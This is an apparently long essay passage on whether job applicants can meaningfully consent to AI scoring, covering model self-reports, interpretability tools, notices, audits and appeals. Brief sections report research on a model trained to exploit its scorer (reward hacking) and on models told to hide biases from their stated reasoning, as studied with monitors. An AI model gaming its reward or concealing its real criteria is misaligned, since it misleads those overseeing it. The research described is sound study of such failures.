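The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the real ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Guesswork can't explain this, because the weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Before the models learned the characters' choices, their answers were almost unrelated to the weights.

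Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for choices the models had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The best figure the researchers had found for people reporting their own weights was about 0.80.

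This counts against the strongest form of premise 3. A model's account of its criteria can be much better than chance, and training can bring it close to the best human results. But even a correlation of 0.74 leaves nearly half of the variation in the weights unexplained. The models also had an easier task than an employer would set, because the researchers supplied the five attributes and the models only had to report how much each one mattered. An employer would also need the model to report criteria the employer hadn't thought of, such as self-preference or a preference for Spanish speakers.

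The training also requires correct answers. Plunkett and colleagues had them because they invented the weights. An employer would first have to measure the effects of many features on its own scoring model, which would already give it much of what it needed for the notice.

It isn't clear that the models were examining themselves. Plunkett and colleagues leave open the possibility that learning the choices also happened to teach the models to describe them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for special self-knowledge more directly. They collected odd behaviour by language models and tried to find its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the output of a short computer function, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min", in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the error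 in only 1 of 30.

The researchers then trained models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved considerably, including on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. But when two models were trained on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so there was no sign that the models had inside information about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson had found much the same in people.

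Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effect of an edit but misled stronger ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. This suggests that an employer should ask narrow questions, such as "Would this answer have scored lower without its second paragraph?", rather than "What do you reward?" The employer could also delete the second paragraph and score the answer again.

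### Giving names to a model's features

Researchers can also bypass the model's replies and study its activations. An activation may consist of thousands of numbers, and a single number usually doesn't correspond to any one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that breaks an activation into parts that are easier to name. It learns a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

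activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Almost all of the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃, … are zero for any given piece of text. Researchers call each direction a feature. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and describes what they have in common.

In 2025, Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to describe the qualities that lead people to choose one answer over another in preference data. An employer could try something similar on its raters' scores before training a model. If the raters favored long answers, the employer might find out in time to correct for this. It would still have to test the trained model, which may have learned other criteria from those scores.

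Other researchers have applied the technique to the scoring model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) names the features of a model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and sorts them by whether they are associated with higher or lower human preference. One feature associated with higher preference concerned ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features for judging truthfulness in another model. Four were directly about whether a statement is correct, but the list also included "concluding or summarizing statements", which false answers can contain too.

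Names like these can mislead when read as a list of criteria, just as the names of the essay features that Hemenway and Wolfe studied can. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards a sparse autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately, whether or not people can understand the parts. Someone has to name the parts afterwards. A name may predict when a feature will be active but describe only something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to. For example, a feature named "Gives specific examples" might respond to proper nouns.

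Sparse autoencoders can also miss the most important idea. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored it. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scorer rated chocolate highly. The sparse autoencoder, trained on general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the scorer. It did not reliably help an AI investigator work out why the model behaved this way.

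### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success in that investigation with a method of their own, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two language models. The first converts an activation into a short description in English, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The researchers report the result as:

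1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error of always guessing the average activation)

A result of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction, and 0 would mean it was no better than guessing the average. The researchers' results were between 0.6 and 0.8. These figures don't measure the share of sentences that were true. The descriptions sometimes included false details, such as naming a historical source that the text hadn't mentioned. The researchers therefore relied more on general themes than on specific details, especially themes that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words.

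The researchers also checked some descriptions by editing them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, converted both descriptions back into activations, and used the difference between them to adjust the model. The model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or a related word about half the time, so the description had evidently captured something that affected the output.

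Šekrst and Geld argue that rebuilding an activation from a description shows only that the description identifies it. "The man in the green hat" can be enough to find someone in a crowd, but it doesn't explain what he is doing there. Similarly, "the applicant sounds confident" might be enough to rebuild an activation that responds to short sentences, if confident applicants in the training data usually spoke in short sentences. An employer that copied the description into a notice would then give applicants the wrong advice.

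Later tests support this worry. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the error. They then tested whether someone could tell this from a description of the model's activations. After they improved the method in several ways, the descriptions were more useful for most of the other tasks they tried, but not for this one.

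They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input. If so, a description of one applicant's activations might not reveal how changing her answer would affect her score. Karvonen and colleagues similarly found that none of three tools, including both kinds of autoencoder, helped an AI system predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

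The descriptions also may not always come from the activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that such tools can pass some tests by reading the conversation alone, and that their descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge instead of that of the model under study.

An employer could still use the descriptions to decide what to test. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B essays written in English by people with nine different native languages. The model usually identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the essays. A scoring model could also carry information about an applicant's first language that doesn't appear in its answers when someone asks. The model may not use that information as a criterion, but an employer that found it would have good reason to check whether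 it affects the score.

### What an employer could put in a notice

An employer could use all of these methods, including simply asking the model, to collect possible influences. It could then test each one by changing past answers and scoring them again, and publish the results. A notice might read:

"A language model will score your answers. We tested 40 features on 2,000 past answers. Six of them changed the pass rate by 2 points or more, and we list them below with the size of each effect. To check our method, we secretly added 20 influences to a copy of the model, and the method found 17. The model may also respond to things we did not test."

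The figures are invented, but the check on the method isn't far-fetched. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply 40 secret biases without mentioning them in its reasoning, and their software detected 85%. If an employer's tests were equally sensitive and had found six real influences, a rough estimate of the total would be:

6 / 0.85 ≈ 7

So it would probably have missed about one. This assumes that real influences are as easy to detect as planted ones, which may be too optimistic. Arcuschin and colleagues' six misses happened because the software wrongly classified the bias as cited in the model's reasoning. An employer could avoid that mistake by listing every influence it found, whether or not the reasoning mentioned it. The more worrying misses would be influences that nobody had thought to propose, and the 85% figure is weak evidence about how often those occur. Repeating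 the search should help. When the researchers ran theirs five times on loan decisions, every run found an influence of gender, but one missed the influence of English proficiency.

The employer would also have to run the tests with its own prompt. Karvonen and Marks found little bias until they added a company's name and a description of its culture, so a vendor's results from a generic prompt might not hold for a particular employer. The results also might not hold after a model update, so a notice should give the date of the tests and the model version tested.

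The model's own account of what it rewards could be a useful source of ideas for these tests. But the employer should leave any untested part of that account out of the notice, because an applicant couldn't tell the findings from claims that only sound right.

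## Whether applicants are free to refuse, and what they do when told

Even a complete and accurate notice is of little use to an applicant who can't realistically refuse. Her consent must also be voluntary, a condition missing from the three-premise argument.

### Threats, unfair terms and a lack of options

An employer coerces an applicant if it threatens to wrong her unless she agrees, for instance if it threatens to tell other firms that she is dishonest. On all the main views, consent given under such a threat is invalid.

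Whether exploitation invalidates consent is more disputed. Suppose an applicant has been out of work for a year, and an employer will interview her only if it can keep her recording for ten years and train other products on it. The employer is taking unfair advantage of her need. Many philosophers think her consent can still be valid because the interview leaves her better off, even though the employer wrongs her by setting those terms.

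Often an applicant faces no threat or unfair demand but has no good alternative. A patient with a burst appendix has only one sensible option, and few people would say that her surgeon operates without consent. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti has argued that a choice isn't voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. If so, the patient's choice isn't voluntary, and either her consent is invalid or valid consent doesn't have to be voluntary in this sense. The second seems more plausible.

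Most employers that insist on AI scoring are attaching a condition to an offer, as a restaurant does when it requires waiters to work weekends. They aren't threatening anyone, because they don't owe every applicant a hearing. That would change if the law entitled applicants to a human rater, because an employer that dropped everyone who declined AI scoring would then be withholding something it owed them.

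American law already entitles disabled workers to reasonable accommodations. In a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit, the ACLU (2025) alleged that Intuit required a deaf employee to take a HireVue interview for a promotion. Parts of the audio allegedly had no subtitles, and she was not given the human-written captions she had requested. According to HR Dive, the ACLU also alleged that Intuit then rejected her because of her communication style. If the allegations are true, Intuit made the promotion conditional on her going without an accommodation it owed her, which is much closer to coercion than a mere lack of options is.

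### Why European regulators doubt consent given to employers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground to process personal data. Consent is one, but only if the person gives it freely. *Recital 43*, as reproduced by the DPO Centre, says that consent should not count where there is a "clear imbalance" between the two sides. It also presumes that consent isn't free if a contract depends on it but could be carried out without it.

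WP29, a group of European data protection regulators, concluded that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on their employers. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, extends the concern to applicants and adds that people should be confident that refusing won't harm their current or future employment. A company that makes people choose between consenting and going without its service can't defend the consent by pointing to its competitors, according to a summary of *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) on JD Supra, a legal news site. The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board, which replaced WP29. By the same logic, a hotel chain couldn't defend applicants' consent to AI scoring by saying they could have applied to another hotel.

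The Greek regulator fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 for wrongly relying on its staff's consent, according to the law firm Blake Morgan.

The guidance covers the use of data, not standards of judgement, and it sets a presumption about a type of relationship. Some applicants may consent freely, but regulators can't investigate how badly each one needs the job, so a general presumption is reasonable.

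Ruling out consent as a legal ground can also leave applicants with less control, because the employer must then find another ground, and most of the others don't require the applicant's agreement. In Illinois, an applicant can at least stop the employer from using the model on her video. But Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that the GDPR separately gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made entirely by machines.

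### How many people refuse

AI interviews have become hard to avoid. Axios (2026) reported that an AI system had interviewed about 63% of US applicants. In a survey covered by Fortune (2026), 38% of candidates had withdrawn from a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12% said they would. Withdrawing meant giving up the chance of the job, so the figures don't show how many would have declined if they could have seen a person instead. People who already have a job have less to lose by withdrawing, and *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (Cawley, 2026) reports that they are doing so.

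A field experiment suggests that AI scoring may not be what puts most people off recorded interviews. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, followed 3,296 applicants for real technology jobs in the US. When applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. Of the 94 invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, but only 40% of those asked to record their answers did so. The researchers told some of this last group that AI would evaluate the recordings and others that the hiring team would. Mentioning AI lowered completion by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

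Recruiters and a commercial model then each rated the completed interviews. Like HireVue's, the model used RoBERTa and scored only the transcripts. Its scores correlated at only 0.43 with the recruiters', so an applicant's result could depend heavily on which of them rated her. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, yet the model ranked women higher than the recruiters did. Some of the women who abandoned an AI-scored interview may therefore have been rated more favourably by the model than by a recruiter.

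There seem to be no comparable figures for people who opt out of AI scoring and stay in the running. To measure how much job seekers value being able to opt out, Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 Americans to choose between pairs of invented hiring systems with randomly varied features. People were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose a system that let applicants opt for human evaluation from the start. The effect was about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, so people may value the option for more than protection against mistakes. But the choices were hypothetical, and the option had no drawback.

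About 8% of the participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply to employers that used it. Their consent could still be valid, since people can consent to things they disapprove of, but an employer shouldn't assume that applicants who tick a consent box approve of AI hiring.

### When applicants could choose an AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied what applicants do when they have a choice. They worked with a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned each of the 67,056 eligible applications, out of 70,884 received, to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI only asked the questions. In every group, human recruiters reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and decided whether to make an offer,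 and the firm told applicants this.

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

Applicants in the AI group were about 12% more likely to get an offer. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) reported no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

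Among applicants who made a choice, 78% picked the AI, including 82% for remote interviews and 69% of people who applied in person. Convenience was probably part of the reason, since the AI could interview people immediately. The process may also have steered applicants toward the AI, because anyone who didn't choose in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Among applicants with no choice, about 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the person didn't want to talk to it.

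The 78% figure is weak evidence that people are willing to be scored by a model. These applicants chose who would ask the questions, knowing that a person would judge the answers.

Applicants' choice of interviewer may still have affected the criteria they were judged by. Jabarian and Henkel compared how recruiters weighed the evidence about people who had applied in person and could not choose their interviewer. After a human interview, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9 percentage point higher chance of an offer. After an AI interview, the difference was only about 4 points. Recruiters gave more weight to the language test after an AI interview, when a score one standard deviation higher was associated with an increase of about 14 points, compared with about 11 after a human interview.

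An applicant who picked the AI was therefore probably picking a process that gave more weight to the language test. Those who picked the AI averaged slightly lower on that test, at 3.14 out of 6 against 3.37 for those who picked a human. The firm could hardly have warned them about the difference in weight, since the researchers discovered it by analysing the recruiters' decisions afterwards.

These applicants consented to the procedure, which the firm had described accurately. But they chose based on what they believed about the two options, so their choice can't show that the criteria didn't matter to them. The firm could test this by telling half of its future applicants about the different weights before they choose. If 78% of both halves picked the AI, the information would not have mattered to most people. If the share fell to 50% among those who were told, many of the others would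 have agreed only because they didn't know.

### What makes refusal real

An applicant who refuses needs an equivalent way to be considered by a person for the same job. New York City requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative process but, as Wang and colleagues note, doesn't require employers to provide one. HireVue's opt-out, which sends the same answers to a recruiter, is much closer to an equivalent.

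Applicants also shouldn't be penalized for refusing, and a delay can penalize them. If the model scores answers the same night but a recruiter needs three weeks, the employer may fill the job before anyone watches the interview of an applicant who opted out.

The hardest condition to enforce is that the employer draws no conclusions from the refusal. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi built with data from the Philippine experiment. In it, applicants gain and firms lose if firms ignore which interviewer people choose, but if firms treat the choice as evidence of ability, weaker applicants are worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random, even when everyone understands what the choice reveals.

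In the experiment, weaker applicants were more likely to choose the AI, so a firm that judged applicants by this choice would have penalised them for accepting the AI, not for refusing it. A rule against penalising refusal wouldn't protect those who accepted, so employers would have to ignore the choice altogether.

Employers could also make it harder for recruiters to tell who declined AI scoring. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants decline. If the employer also sends recruiters 200 randomly chosen applicants who accepted, half of the people the recruiters rate will have accepted. A recruiter who doesn't know which applicants declined can't hold it against them. The employer would have to pay for 200 extra ratings.

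### Guessing what the model rewards

An applicant who agrees to AI scoring still has to decide how to present herself. If the notice doesn't mention the criteria, she will probably guess what they are. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect AI to assess them.

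In one study, people rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approach tasks. They averaged 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI assessor. These differences are small but could affect who gets hired. If an employer accepted only people who scored at least 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Most of the studies used online volunteers, though a pilot with 278 freelancers applying for a real job found a similar difference.

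The participants seemed to believe that AI gives more weight to analysis than to emotion or intuition. When the researchers asked people to consider why they might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When the researchers asked for reasons why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition, people presented themselves as less analytical than those assessed by a human. Telling people that a human would make the final decision after AI handled the early stages weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

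An applicant might agree to AI scoring because she thinks her logical manner will give her an advantage. She could easily be wrong. HireVue's models learned from human ratings of qualities such as teamwork, so she might score lower if she leaves her colleagues' feelings out of a story about a conflict. The employer hasn't lied to her, but it can now foresee her mistake. If its tests show that analytical answers don't score higher, it could tell applicants so in one sentence.

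### Whether publishing criteria invites faking

In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), Goergen and colleagues recommend "radical transparency" about what AI evaluates. An employer might object that applicants would fake whatever criteria it published. If a hotel chain announced that its model scores long answers higher, applicants would pad theirs, and length would no longer tell them apart. Applicants are already adapting without an official list. Cawley reports in *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (2026) that they are rewriting their CVs to get past AI screening.

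Some criteria are hard to fake because meeting them requires the quality the employer wants. An applicant who learns that a typing test requires 70 accurate words a minute can pass only by typing that fast. If she practises until she can, the employer gets a better typist. But an applicant who learns that a model gives higher scores for the phrase "handle change" can use the phrase without being adaptable.

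Most interview criteria fall somewhere in between. If a model rewards specific examples of changing a plan, people who have adapted to change can provide one more easily, but a good liar can invent one. So the effect of publishing a criterion depends on who benefits most from knowing it. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* similarly argues that the effect of applicants' AI use on screening depends on whether the people it helps most are also the most expert.

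Suppose an adaptable applicant would score 4.0 and a less adaptable one 3.6. The employer then announces that it rewards specific examples. The first applicant has plenty and gains 0.5, while the second struggles to invent one and gains 0.1. The gap grows from 0.4 to 0.8, so announcing the criterion has made the scores more useful. If the employer instead announces that it rewards length, the second applicant might gain 0.6 by padding, while the first, who already gives long answers, gains nothing. The less adaptable applicant would then score higher, 4.2 to 4.0.

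The employer could keep quiet about length, but its model would still favour talkative people and anyone whose coach had worked this out, so it would do better to retrain the model. A harder case is a criterion that works only while applicants don't know about it. Perhaps people who say "we" about past projects make better colleagues, but this would stop being a useful sign once everyone learned to say it. Learned evaluators are good at finding such patterns, and publishing those patterns could make the scores less accurate. The employer could reasonably tell applicants that it is withholding some criteria because they would be easy to copy, and applicants could decide whether to accept that.

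The risk of faking is a much weaker excuse for withholding criteria that would lead someone to refuse, such as a penalty for repeated words. An applicant with a stammer who knew about the penalty could ask for a recruiter instead, but she couldn't use that knowledge to fake a quality she lacks.

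## Limits, audits, explanations and appeals in place of known criteria

An employer can't tell an applicant all of its model's criteria if nobody knows them. She may still be able to consent to the procedure, much as a winemaker can enter a blind tasting without knowing the judges' tastes. But without a list of criteria, she needs some other way to predict how the model will score her and to check afterwards whether it scored her properly. Lawmakers have tried four partial substitutes: limits on what a model may use, published audits, explanations of individual scores, and appeals to a person.

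### Limits and proxies

A limit specifies what can't affect an applicant's score. It is usually short, she can read it before she agrees, and it can stay true when the vendor retrains the model. For example, a model that receives only a transcript can't score her smile, even after retraining.

The law sets some limits. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work. Illinois bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) calls the Illinois ban "an explicit warning against seemingly neutral variables".

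The warning is needed because a model barred from using a fact can use a good proxy for it instead. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a married couple, the Hanssons, who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband received a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination. But the bank's reply could not have settled the matter, because a learned model can treat men and women differently without receiving their gender.

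Gaps in a CV may work in the same way. In a lawsuit against the software company Workday, one applicant alleges that its screening tools treat gaps in employment, which often reflect medical leave, as a proxy for disability. A federal judge let that claim go ahead in June 2026, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026). Suppose that 80% of applicants with a disability have such a gap, compared with 10% of other applicants, and that a model takes off half a point for one. The average loss in each group is:

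with a disability: 80% × 0.5 = 0.4

without: 10% × 0.5 = 0.05

The employer could truthfully say that its model receives no information about disability, yet the model would still penalize disabled applicants eight times as much as other applicants on average. If the employer removed employment gaps from the data, the model might learn to use the number of jobs a person has held since graduating instead. Almost everything in a CV has some connection with age, health or background, so an employer that removed every possible proxy would have little left to score.

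Legislators can forbid an effect instead of an input, as Illinois also does. Texas's narrower law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI with the intent to discriminate, and Epstein Becker Green points out that an unequal effect alone doesn't violate it. Such a rule hardly applies to unwritten criteria, at least until an employer discovers one and decides to keep using it.

To check for unequal effects, an employer has to know each applicant's group, but it may have promised not to collect that information. In July 2026 the EU eased this conflict with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). An employer could keep the group data away from the model, use it only for testing, and explain this to applicants.

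A notice should distinguish between the data a model receives and the criteria it uses. An engineer can check the statement "The model does not receive your age" in an afternoon by looking at the data feed, but nobody can know whether "The model does not consider your age" is true without testing the model, because that is a claim about its criteria.

### What an audit tells an applicant

Audits measure a system's effects. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit, post a summary online and notify applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice has to identify the job qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, which an employer can probably do by naming what the tool is meant to measure.

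The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might well be breaking other laws.

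For tools that produce scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could favour one group heavily and still report a ratio of 1. The audits don't show what raises a score, and because the law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, they don't show how applicants with a stammer fare.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in all. Just over half included at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose the tool advanced 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women and half of the men, for a ratio of 0.9, and that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would lie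 between these extremes:

none of the 50 advanced: 45 / 150 = 30%, a ratio of 0.6

all of the 50 advanced: 95 / 150 ≈ 63%, a ratio of about 1.27

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accepted that its assumption was extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

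Auditors may also pool data from different employers and jobs. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and does the reverse for office jobs. Within each job, the less successful group's success rate is 0.67 times the other group's. When the data are pooled, each group has 100 successes out of 200, so the ratio is 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found that hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

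Pooling makes it hard for applicants to know whose results they are reading. Gerchick and colleagues thought the audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington probably drew on some of the same analyses. If an employer has too little real data, its auditor may use test data instead. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

### How few employers posted anything

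In late 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

The figures can't show whether nearly all the employers were breaking the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Two employers could use the same model and only one of them would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it didn't. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent to applicants later.

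Published audits probably overrepresent good results. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market were below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Keeping tests private may have become easier, because a magistrate judge in the Workday case held in May 2026 that lawyer-client privilege may protect bias tests done at a lawyer's direction, though not the underlying facts about how the tools performed.

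The city did little to find out who was complying. The New York State Comptroller published a review of its enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that one test caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts the kind of audit these companies published.

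The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. That may change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, and a new commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

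Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it might not leave applicants better informed. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports they found explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. An employer could do better by publishing the pass rates for that job at the cut-off it actually uses, along with the number of applicants whose group it doesn't know.

### Explanations after the decision

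Audits describe results for groups, but a rejected applicant wants to know about her own score. European law gives her some help in finding out. In the leading case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how the check had worked. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied. The Court required the explanation to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*.

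The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, not merely plausible. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the result it gave the customer and the one it had produced.

The company did not have to hand over its algorithm. If even an explanation would expose a trade secret, a court can examine the material in private, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. This works well when a company knows its criteria and wants to hide them, but if the criteria are unwritten, the judge would find a list of weights and understand the criteria no better than the applicant does.

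The Court suggested that a company might instead tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the insurer's message to the driver about her trips at night. Suppose a very simple model scores interviews like this, with a pass mark of 3.5:

score = 1.5 + 0.4 × specific examples + 0.2 × minutes of speech

An applicant who gives two examples in five minutes scores 1.5 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 3.3 and fails. The employer could tell her that she would have passed with one more example, which would have raised her score to 3.7, or with one more minute of talking, which would have raised it to exactly 3.5. Both explanations are true and an honest reply would include both, but the employer would much rather send only the one about examples.

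Engineers can find counterfactuals for a real model by editing the transcript and scoring it again. Like any local explanation, a counterfactual may not hold for other people's answers or another version of the model, and it comes too late to inform her consent.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a broader right. It applies when an employer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, even if a person makes the final choice. An applicant can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision affects her significantly and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A cautious employer might reply that the model gave her a low score for adaptability and that the recruiter relied on it, which would describe the system's role without stating any of the criteria behind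 the score.

The right's start date is a little uncertain. The Digital Omnibus postponed many obligations for recruitment tools to 2 December 2027 but kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a tool as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections, so an employer could argue that there are no high-risk recruitment tools for applicants to ask about until December 2027.

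American legislators have been more reluctant to require explanations. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants which categories of personal data a hiring tool analyses and how it assesses them. Earlier versions of the bill also required employers to give the core reasons for an adverse decision, but the Washington Legal Foundation notes that the final law does not.

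### Appeals to a person

The European Court wanted the customer to have an explanation partly so that she could contest the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to avoid significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Someone who consents can still ask for human intervention, put her side of the case and contest the result. This is a sensible rule for learned evaluators, because an applicant who agrees to be judged by a model can't have agreed in advance to every mistake it might make.

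The word "solely" lets employers argue, as it does in Illinois, that a recruiter who glanced at each score made the decision. The Court made that harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it.

It is less clear what the reviewer should do. She might look for a mistake in the process, such as a transcript in which "I led the team" has become "I left the team", then correct it and run the model again. Or she might watch the interview and rate it herself. The experiment by Avery and colleagues suggests that her rating would often differ from the model's without either being mistaken. This kind of appeal gives the applicant a second judge whose criteria are also partly unwritten. It also gives people who know how to ask a second chance that others don't get. An employer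 could reduce that unfairness by having a recruiter rate everyone who narrowly failed, without showing her the model's scores.

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, would have let people correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer where that was technically feasible. It never took effect, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side, and a judge suspended enforcement. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Epstein Becker Green describes the new act as narrower. It drops the earlier act's risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments and focuses on notice and disclosure. The state filed draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October, and xAI may ask for an injunction within 28 days of the final rules. A Colorado employer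 that wants to offer applicants a dependable appeal would therefore be wise to write the terms into its own notice.

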